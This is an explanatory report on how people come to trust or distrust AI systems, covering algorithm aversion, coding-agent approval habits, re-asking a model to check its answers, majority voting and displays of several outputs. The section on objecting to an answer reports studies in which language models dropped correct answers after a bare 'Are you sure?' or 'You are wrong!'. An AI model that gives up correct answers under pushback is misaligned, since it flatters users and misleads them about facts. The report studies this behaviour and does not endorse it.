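Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The pattern was the same in the other four studies. The model was more accurate than people in all five, so rejecting it cost participants money on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

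This may happen partly because people expect so much of machines at first. Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, had people do sums or identify emotions in photographs after seeing a partner's answer. The partner was an AI, a robot or a person, and gave 12 right answers, then 12 wrong ones, then 12 right ones. Participants trusted the AI more than the person during the first 12 problems. When the errors began, trust in the AI fell more than trust in the person, but the researchers report no significant difference between trust ratings for the three partners after that.

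Later research limits the original finding in other ways. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reviews evidence of both too little and too much reliance. In one study it cites, retail managers ignored profitable price recommendations because they didn't trust the software. In another, wrong AI outputs led radiologists to misdiagnose cases they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. Anthis and colleagues found that people bid only modestly less for a diagram tool shown failing five times in ten than for one shown failing once.

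The original experiments may also exaggerate how strongly people will react to an agent. A forecast of a student's rank is rarely exactly right, so participants who watched the model saw it miss repeatedly. But if an agent handles 95% of refunds correctly, about 60% of users will see no errors in their first ten runs. These users are more likely to trust it too much, while aversion is mainly a risk among the 40% who see a failure.

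### When the errors come first

Two users can see the same results and still disagree because they saw them in a different order. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, with labels that appeared to come from an AI system. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 participants in the analysis had taken at least a year of university entomology courses. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five pictures.

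Experts who saw the wrong labels first had much lower trust on average. Their trust rose only slightly when the labels became correct, and five of the 27 said it had fallen over time. One noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes "were too scandalous". Experts who saw the right labels first started with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Novices trusted the system regardless of the order and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't recognise a wrong label.

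Low trust was a sensible response to a system that was wrong more than half the time. But if its success rate had been constant, the chance of all 21 errors coming before all 19 successes would have been about one in 131 billion. An expert who saw that sequence had good reason to think the system had improved and to start trusting it. Because the experiment used such an extreme order, it can't show how long a morning of failures with an agent would affect a user who saw a normal mixture of results afterwards.

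### How trust should move from run to run

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging these reactions. Suppose a user's estimate of the success rate is *m*, with the weight of *N* earlier runs. She sees one more run and scores it *x*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If she uses a Beta distribution, her new estimate is

m + (x − m) / (N + 1)

She moves her estimate towards each new result by a fraction of the gap between them, and that fraction shrinks as she gains experience. An early failure therefore lowers her estimate more than a late one would, but if the success rate is constant, the order of the results doesn't affect her final estimate.

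Some people may depart from this by always moving their estimate by the same fraction, which gives recent runs too much weight. Others may form an opinion after a few runs and then stop revising it. The table shows the final estimates of three users who all start from Beta(9, 1), an estimate of 90%, and then see nine successes and one failure.

| How the user revises her estimate | Failure first | Failure last |
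|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 90% | 90% |
| Always moves one-fifth of the way | 96% | 79% |
| By Bayes' rule, but stops after three runs | 85% | 92% |

The second user can be right, because recent runs deserve more weight than old ones if the provider keeps changing the model. Like the experts who saw the wrong labels first, the third user barely changed her opinion after seeing later results.

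It is less clear whether people generally change their beliefs too much or too little. The law of small numbers implies that they will read too much into a few runs, but participants in Biswas and colleagues' study changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. The same person could make both errors, by jumping to a conclusion after three runs and then holding on to it for the next 30.

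Users may also stop learning because they stop seeing results. An agent with a 95% success rate will fail at least once in its first three runs for about one user in seven. If those users give up at the first failure, they will have seen it fail at least a third of the time, and nothing will correct that impression. Users who trust the agent too much can underestimate how often it fails. If a clerk checks one refund in five and assumes the rest are fine, a true failure rate of 5% will look to her like 1%. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan, which similarly concludes that people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

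### What users of coding agents do with experience

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

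Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, from inspecting each step when they are new to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong once they are experienced. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which fits this account. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so lighter supervision did not come with worse results.

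However, the comparison between new and experienced users covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These enthusiasts may have trusted the agent more from the start, and people put off by early failures would never have reached 750. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stepped in on the runs that needed it.

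Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence of complacency. Users approved 97% of requests for permission, but this figure proves little by itself because most of the commands were probably harmless, and users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

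Fifty harmless requests are a good reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too, but they don't justify approving a command that is obviously dangerous to anyone who reads it. Many of the testers approved one anyway, so they had probably stopped reading. This result calls for some caution because Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace these requests, the testers were not risking their own code, and those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the beginning.

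The evidence that people stop reading repeated approval requests is stronger than the evidence that experienced users compensate by watching the agent's work. Programmers may have both learned when an agent needs help and become careless about approvals. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making the automated check the default, so newer logs will reflect a different kind of supervision.

Using a tool doesn't always correct a mistaken opinion of it. Qi and Wang describe a 2025 experiment by the evaluator METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards they still believed they had saved time. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but programmers can presumably still misjudge how much time they save if nobody measures it.

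Some users make the opposite mistake and give up too soon. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate how well each user understood the task. When sessions ran into trouble, such as a failed test, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Yet 60% of novices' troubled sessions still achieved at least part of what the user wanted, so an error was often a poor reason to stop. Undertrust is only one possible explanation for this gap. Anthropic suggests that people who understand the task are better at correcting the agent when it goes wrong.

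The insect experts lost trust after early errors, but the coding experts mostly kept using the agent. One difference is that the insect experts could only watch, while a programmer can correct the agent and try again. That would fit the finding that people accept imperfect algorithms more readily when they can modify the results.

### What each error costs, and how to recognise it

Whether overtrust or undertrust loses more money depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose that the thousand shops can each pay £1 for a check that catches every mistake, and that the agent fails on 5% of refunds. If a wrong refund costs £40, an unchecked refund loses £2 on average. The 60% of shops that dropped the checks because they saw no failures in their trials therefore lose £1 more per refund than they would by checking. If a wrong refund costs only £10, an unchecked refund loses 50p on average. The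 other 40% then lose money, because they spend £1 on each check to save 50p.

Qi and Wang find a different asymmetry in a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited time between projects done with an AI. If the worker overrates the AI, they put too little effort into each project, and within a certain range, a more capable AI can reduce total output. If the worker underrates it, a better AI still raises output, but more slowly. Underrating the AI can benefit the firm, because the worker takes on fewer projects and so spends less on AI. A firm would need its own figures to know whether the model's results apply to it.

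The clearest sign of overtrust is that people have stopped finding errors without any reason to think the agent has improved. If the shop's trials suggested a 5% failure rate, and staff have reported only two wrong refunds out of the last 500, they have probably missed some. The manager can find out by carefully rechecking 50 of those refunds, chosen at random. If the agent still fails 5% of the time, she has about a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake. She should also be suspicious if clerks approve refunds faster than they could read them, or reject fewer towards the end of a shift. If someone proposes dropping the checks because "nothing has gone wrong", she should ask how many refunds anyone has actually checked.

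A common sign of undertrust is a vivid story about one failure, told by someone who can't say how many times the agent succeeded. The failure may also have happened before the last change of model. Another sign is that staff expect perfection from the agent but not from each other. If clerks also get one refund in 20 wrong, with similar consequences, the agent's 5% failure rate is not a reason to prefer them. Staff also trust the agent too little if the shop's records show that they often overrule it and that it was usually right when they did.

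Members of a team can disagree about an agent's reliability without any of them having reasoned badly. If five colleagues each try the agent ten times, and it fails on 5% of runs, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them will see a failure and at least one will not. They should combine their results before they argue about who is right, so that they can judge from 50 runs instead of ten.

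## Asking the same question again to check an answer

Trials show how well a system does in general, but often the manager wants to know whether one answer is right. Suppose she asks a chatbot how many years a British company must keep its sales records for tax, and it answers seven when the correct answer is six. She could check the tax office's website, but it is quicker to ask the chatbot again. Whether that helps depends on how likely the second answer is to repeat a mistake in the first.

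### Four ways to ask again

If a user asks the same question in a new conversation, or regenerates the reply, the same model processes the same words. A mistake from an unlucky draw of tokens will probably not recur, but one the model learned in training probably will, and so will one from a document it retrieves both times.

Rewording the question may also expose a mistake that depended on the original phrasing, though the benefit varies. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from past American law school admission tests, using three very different prompts. The prompt made no significant difference to any model's overall accuracy, and GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three. But in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) cites a test in which just shuffling the multiple-choice options cut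 the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%.

The manager could instead type "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. The model then receives its first answer and her doubt as input, so its second answer depends on both, which makes this the least independent of the four checks.

Another developer's model usually gives the most independent check, because it has been trained differently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which one model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. The manager should ask the second model the original question without showing it the first model's answer, so that it doesn't just react to that answer.

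TELUS Digital (2026), which sells AI training and testing services, polled 1,000 American users of AI assistants, and 60% said they had asked an assistant "Are you sure?" or a similar question at least a few times. Only 45% said they always or usually check AI answers against other sources.

Users also reword questions and start again, often to get a better reply rather than to check the first one. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, studied a year of ChatGPT logs from 36 American undergraduates and describe rephrasing, adding context and restarting as ways to "repair" a conversation after an inadequate reply. This is sensible when the reply is plainly useless, but risky when it just isn't the answer the user hoped for. If the right answer is no and the model gets it right 80% of the time, a user who wants a yes and asks up to three times will get one 49%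 of the time.

### When matching answers are evidence

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a user's questions and answers each of these correctly in 95% of runs. On the other 20%, it has learned a misconception, which it repeats in 90% of runs. The remaining replies are stray answers that seldom match each other, so we can ignore them. If *k* replies from separate conversations all match, the chance that they are right is

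0.8 × 0.95^k / (0.8 × 0.95^k + 0.2 × 0.9^k)

This is 81% for one reply and 82% for three. The second and third replies add so little because the model repeats its misconceptions nearly as reliably as its correct answers.

Now suppose the model has no fixed misconceptions, and that on a question it doesn't know, it has a 9% chance of giving each of ten wrong answers. The chance that three replies to such a question give the same wrong answer is 10 × 0.09³, or about 0.7%, so three matching replies are almost certainly right.

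| Matching replies | Right, if errors repeat one misconception | Right, if errors scatter over ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 82% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 87% | over 99.9% |

The user can't tell from the matching replies which column applies, but she can sometimes guess from the question. If she asks a model to multiply two long numbers, it could give many different wrong answers, so matching answers are reassuring. But the question about tax records has few plausible answers, and the model may have seen "seven years" many times in advice written for other countries.

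Asking a different model helps most in the misconception case. Suppose the second model gives the right answer to 80% of the questions the first model answers correctly, and repeats the first model's misconception on 10% of the rest, which is close to the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. After three matching replies from the first model, the chance that the answer is right is 82%, or odds of 4.7 to 1. If the second model agrees, the odds rise eightfold and the chance rises to about 97%. Ten matching replies from the first model alone would give only 87%. The true benefit may be smaller, because the 9.6% comes from one pair of models, and two models trained on the same web pages could easily share a popular misconception.

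### Majority voting and semantic entropy

Software can automate the re-asking. The simplest method, called self-consistency, samples many replies to the same question and returns the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early example in which a vote over 40 samples raised a Google model's score on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. This can work even when the model is right less than half the time. If it is right in 30% of runs and its wrong answers vary widely, the right answer will still usually be the most common.

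However, majority voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is the most likely one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. A majority vote is then right only 35% of the time with three replies, 27% with nine and 15% with 25. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this pattern in small models on hard science questions. It also found that the level of agreement among a few samples could not show which questions were safe to vote on.

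Voting needs answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters. Semantic entropy is designed for answers in ordinary sentences. It samples several replies and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "six years" and "keep them for six years" count as one answer. It then measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form, the formula is

−Σ_c p_c × ln(p_c)

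where p_c is the share of replies in group *c*. If ten replies all mean the same thing, the result is 0. If seven say six years, two say seven and one says five, it is 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value is a warning that the model may be making up its answer.

Both methods detect instability, so neither can detect an error that the model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that stayed the same in all 15 samples. These low scores were almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected errors with no variation to measure. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer unstable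 errors but about as many stable ones, or slightly more. Stable errors may therefore make up a larger share of mistakes as models improve.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. In one set of hard science questions, for example, the smaller model's chance of such a match rose from 65% to 77%. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Matching answers from a reasoning model may therefore deserve more trust than those from an older model, mainly because each answer is more likely to be right on its own.

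How much trust consistent answers deserve also depends on the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on hard science questions. When at least 80% of its replies agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. That figure may not be precise because, as Althoubi points out, students on a graduate course submitted the runs without recording the exact version of the model. But *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which used GPT-4.1 models on similar science questions and on competition mathematics, also found that high-agreement answers were right only 42% to 83% of the time.

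On the law school questions, agreement was a much more reliable sign that an answer was correct. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 93% of the 1,037 questions, and Ku's figures imply that about 99% or more of those answers were correct. Voting raised GPT-5's score only from 97.3% to 99.0%, but there was little room for improvement. It corrected 18 of about 28 errors and introduced none, which suggests that most of GPT-5's mistakes on this test were unstable. Ku, however, concludes that leading models repeat their errors identically, so voting hardly helps. That description fits DeepSeek-R1 better, since voting corrected only nine of its 30 or so errors and introduced two new ones.

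### Objecting to an answer

When a user objects, a model may change its answer because it has found a mistake or simply because the user objected. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, which tested how 15 models respond to objections. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged the models' correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with a claim of expertise, and finally with made-up evidence. All 15 models abandoned some correct answers, and about eight in ten of these changes came at the first disagreement. Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

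The figure covers only answers that changed at some point, so it doesn't mean that models drop eight in ten correct answers when someone objects. Illingworth (2026) notes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report also doesn't give separate results for each model in this experiment. He tried a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with nine conversations each, and none changed its answer at the first objection. Nine conversations are too few to be conclusive, since a model that gives in more than a quarter of the time could still keep its answer in all nine.

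The UNESCO test challenged only correct answers, so it can't show how often an objection corrects a wrong one. A user needs to know that as well as how often an objection spoils a right answer, since she doesn't know which kind she has. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted both for four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each first answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!".

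| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": rescues / regressions | "You are wrong!": rescues / regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 11 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 18 / 14 |

GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its correct answers after "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 71% of its correct answers after "You are wrong!". In those cases, a reversal was poor evidence that the first answer had been wrong. When Gemini 3 Pro changed its answer after "Are you sure?", it more often corrected a wrong answer than dropped a correct one, but it changed only nine answers in 200 questions. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Saadat and Nemzer didn't report how many answers would have changed if they had asked the question afresh,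 so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

One likely cause of regressions is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies. Saadat and Nemzer cite a 2023 study in which human and automated raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

An answer that survives a challenge isn't necessarily right either. Gemini 3 Pro seldom dropped a correct answer, but it corrected only seven of its 31 initial wrong answers after "Are you sure?" and 11 after "You are wrong!". Chen, a scientist at the Singaporean research agency A*STAR, describes chatbots that "refuse to back down over undeniable facts", such as the current year. Training a model to resist pressure can also make it reject valid corrections.

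### Why a changed answer looks like ignorance

If a colleague first says the shop must keep its records for six years and then says seven, the manager will reasonably conclude that the colleague doesn't know. People who know something rarely change their answer when someone repeats the question. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) compared 400 people with seven language models of the time in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. They repeatedly asked simple questions about short texts, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy if "Lucy was deceived by Mary". People mostly answered correctly and almost never changed their answers, while the models gave the same answer all three times on only 66% to 83% of questions.

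Those models are long out of date, and the questions tested reading rather than general knowledge. But the comparison helps explain why a changed answer from an AI can mislead people. Suppose a person who knows the answer changes it 2% of the time, and a person who is guessing changes it half the time. A change is then 25 times as likely from the guesser. For the model with fixed misconceptions described earlier, two replies from separate conversations will differ about 10% of the time on questions it knows and 19% of the time on questions it doesn't. A difference raises the chance that it doesn't know the answer from 20% to only 33%. If its errors are scattered rather than fixed, the chance rises to 70%. In both cases, a difference is a good reason to check, but not to assume that the first answer was wrong.

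Users don't always judge a changed answer from an AI as they would one from a person. In TELUS Digital's poll, 14% said an assistant had changed its answer when questioned. Of these, 25% thought the new answer was more accurate, 8% thought it was less accurate, 40% said it felt the same, and 26% couldn't tell which was correct. The poll recorded only impressions, so it can't show whether they were right, but it suggests that asking "Are you sure?" often doesn't help people judge the answer.

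### When to ask again and when to look it up

Re-asking is most useful for finding answers that need a proper check, especially when there are too many to check them all. The manager could proceed as follows:

1. If a mistake would be expensive and a good source is available, go straight to the source. For the tax question, that is the tax office's guidance. She should do the same for recent changes, local rules and obscure facts, where a model may have learned little or have learned something out of date. For a refund, the source is the order record and the shop's written policy.

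2. Otherwise, ask again in a new conversation. She should word the question neutrally and leave out both the first answer and the one she hopes for. "How long must we keep sales records?" is better than "It's seven years, isn't it?".

3. Decide in advance to get two more replies, and ask a different model for at least one of them. If the first three replies agree, further replies from the same model will seldom tell her much. Estimating the model's success rate would take many more runs, on many different questions.

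4. If any reply differs in substance, look the answer up. Two votes to one is a weak basis for a decision, because the majority may share a misconception. If all three agree, she can accept the answer where a mistake would be cheap to put right, but not where it would be expensive.

5. If she thinks an answer is wrong, give the model a specific reason or ask for a source, instead of typing "Are you sure?". She should then check the reason or open the source herself, whether or not the model changes its answer.

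She should not use this method on an agent that acts on her behalf unless she can first undo its action or run it on a copy. If she asks the refund agent to process the kettle return again, it may pay the customer twice.

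## Showing users several outputs at once

A chat window usually shows one reply, so users find out that the system might have answered differently only if they ask again. Few people do this methodically. In *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023), all ten study participants said they would never deliberately send the same query several times and compare the replies. Software could draw several replies to each question and show them side by side, so that users could see how much the replies vary and adjust their trust accordingly. Several experiments have tested whether people respond usefully to this variation.

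### One passage, two or three

In one experiment, 252 online workers in Britain and the United States said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo and answered three questions about the subject. The researchers had used ChatGPT to write one passage with the right answer, the United Kingdom, and one with a wrong answer, Germany. They edited the details to match and made reworded copies of each passage. Eighteen people saw each of the 14 possible sequences of right and wrong passages.

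Reading conflicting passages lowered people's rating of the AI's capacity by about 0.16 standard deviations, after adjustment for other factors. One participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?"

The researchers also report that conflict between passages improved comprehension (β = 0.13), but the evidence for this is weaker. Raw scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the improvement appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the share of passages that were right. In this experiment, passages conflicted exactly when some but not all of them were right, so a regression that adjusts for every possible share can't cleanly separate the two effects. Participants' comments do support the finding; one wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

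The clearest results are about reliance. The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer when their own first answer differed from it (or from the majority of the AI's passages).

| Passages shown | Dropped a wrong answer for the right one | Dropped the right answer for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
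| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When the AI gave only one answer, 89% to 100% of people switched to it, depending on the group, including 18 of the 19 who had initially been right. When three passages were split, about 70% switched to the majority answer. The conflict made people less willing to follow the AI, but there is no sign that it helped them decide when to do so. They switched to the majority answer 71% of the time when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

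The researchers compared one, two and three passages by resampling their participants to simulate assistants of different accuracy. At every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, comprehension was better with two passages than with one, and worse with three than with one, although the harm from three had almost disappeared at 98%. They suggest that people given three passages skimmed them and went with the majority. One participant was confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". Following the majority is often sensible, but it doesn't help when the system repeats the same mistake.

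The advantage of two passages over three may not hold elsewhere. Resampling adds no new people, so the result for a nearly perfect assistant rests mostly on three groups of 18. Everyone also answered the same question, with passages the researchers had edited to conflict on one clear point. The reliance figures do not cover two conflicting passages, because those have no majority to follow.

### Ten answers and no measurable change

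In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 participants, nearly all students, up to ten answers at once. Each participant considered one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. They saw a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers in plain text, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, trust in the system and how human-like it seemed.

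The display had no statistically significant effect on any of these, but that doesn't show that it makes no difference. With 19 people each trying every display, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two displays only if the difference was at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the true effect were 0.16 standard deviations, as in the Nobel experiment, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would require roughly 300 participants. Swoopes and colleagues mention low statistical power as a possible explanation. They also note that most participants studied computer science and that participants had little tendency to see machines as human-like, which left less for the display to change.

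Average trust might also stay the same even if the display worked perfectly. Ten matching answers should raise a user's trust and ten conflicting ones should lower it, so the effects could cancel out across the four questions. With about five people per question, the study could not test this properly.

The interviews suggest that some participants trusted the system less when its answers conflicted and more when they agreed. One who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle concluded that the system "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who kept getting the same main answer about Jupiter, said "I wouldn't even check Google". But some people took variety as a good sign. A participant with the lightbulb question thought the differing answers showed how much the system knew, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Another thought that giving different answers made the system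 more like a person.

The puzzle also shows how a display of ten answers can mislead. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In the set of ten that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, however, eight answers begin by naming Keira. A reader who counted only the opening sentences would have been confident in the wrong answer and would have missed that several of the eight contradict themselves, for example by saying that Keira's brother must be younger.

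The study's interviews make it plausible that single responses foster undue trust, but its measurements don't establish it. Even so, the study is sometimes cited as showing this, for example in *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

### Contradictions inside a single answer

A system can also contradict itself within one reply, and two larger experiments have measured how people respond. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources.

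Three of the 12 explanations the researchers prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. They agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of explaining.

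None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues couldn't tell whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) included right answers with contradictory explanations in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. Another 604 American adults answered similar questions with Theta's help in August 2025. Its answers were right or wrong, and consistent or contradictory, in equal numbers. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones.

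Before the task, about three-quarters of the participants watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model generates text. The companion video described models as potential social partners with their own intentions. The choice of video had no significant effect on overall reliance, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. But people who watched the machine video were more sensitive to contradictions. Their agreement fell from 87% for consistent answers to 57% for contradictory ones, a drop of 30 percentage points, compared with about 20 in the other groups.

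The machine video seems to have made people more alert without making them distrust everything, which is encouraging for anyone who trains staff to use an AI system. However, the contradictions in this experiment gave no clue to which answers were right, since the researchers had put them into right and wrong answers equally often. Participants couldn't know this, and in ordinary use contradictions may well be more common in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' materials had three contradictions in 12 wrong answers and none in 12 right ones, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

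Links to sources were more useful. When answers had no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Unlike a second reply, a source can help by bringing in information from outside the model.

This worked even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Those who opened a source when Theta was wrong gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Some of that gap may be because more careful people are more likely to click. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

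### Better-placed trust, or only less of it

A display that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones. How much this matters depends on how often the system is right. The next table uses Kim and colleagues' results to estimate how often people would end up with the right answer if Theta were more accurate but people reacted to its answers the same way.

| What Theta shows | Theta right 50% of the time | Theta right 90% of the time |
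|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45% | 63% |
| Answer and explanation | 48% | 72% |
| Answer and sources | 53% | 69% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 52% | 74% |

Sources without an explanation work best when Theta is right 50% of the time, but adding an explanation gives better results once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time. Explanations make people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, which helps when most answers are right. When Theta is right 90% of the time, people would do even better to accept every answer without reading further, since they would then be right 90% of the time too. Real users of such a system would probably learn to rely on it more than these participants did, because nobody told the participants how accurate Theta was or whether their answers were correct.

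Conflicting replies raise the same problem. Suppose software draws two replies to every question and flags the ones that conflict, and that this flags 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. For every 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| System's success rate | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Wrong answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 155 | 77% | 180 |
| 95% | 68 | 30% | 30 |
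| 99% | 54 | 7% | 6 |

A user who rejected every flagged answer would usually be right with the 70% system, but with the 99% system she would reject about 12 right answers for every wrong one. With a system this accurate, flags are still useful for choosing which 54 answers to look up, but they are a poor reason to reject them. The flags also miss 60% of the errors in every row, so the absence of a flag doesn't verify an answer.

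Other research has also found that people can become more cautious without making better decisions. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), earlier experiments found that marking uncertain words, or withholding a direct answer, made people rely less on wrong answers, but often took more time and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the system. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Showing several outputs is likely to have the same weakness unless users can check the answers it makes them doubt.

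### Choosing between one output and two

The researchers who ran the Nobel experiment recommend showing one output if a system is right more than about 90% of the time, and two otherwise. This is a reasonable starting point, but they didn't test the 90% threshold, and the right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. For a question about a £5 refund, one answer from a 90% system may be enough. For a question about tax records, the manager might want to see a second answer even if the system is right 97% of the time.

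She could also have the software generate two replies to every question but show the second only when it differs in substance. With the 95% system in the table, she would see a second reply to about 7% of her questions. She would have less to read and might take the conflicts more seriously, but she would pay for both replies every time.

Some questions have no single right answer. If someone asks whether a shop should have a more generous refund policy, two different replies may both be worth reading. In Swoopes and colleagues' interviews, people who had asked for advice were more comfortable with differing answers than people who had asked factual questions. The software should present such replies as alternatives, because a warning about inconsistency would suggest that one of them must be wrong.

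### Marking the differences

Readers of two long replies may miss the one detail that matters, so it helps to highlight it. Highlighting every changed word would mark too much. Before their main experiment, the Nobel researchers compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies to the same question, and the most common difference was in wording alone. For the question about tax records, the software should highlight only "six years" and "seven years".

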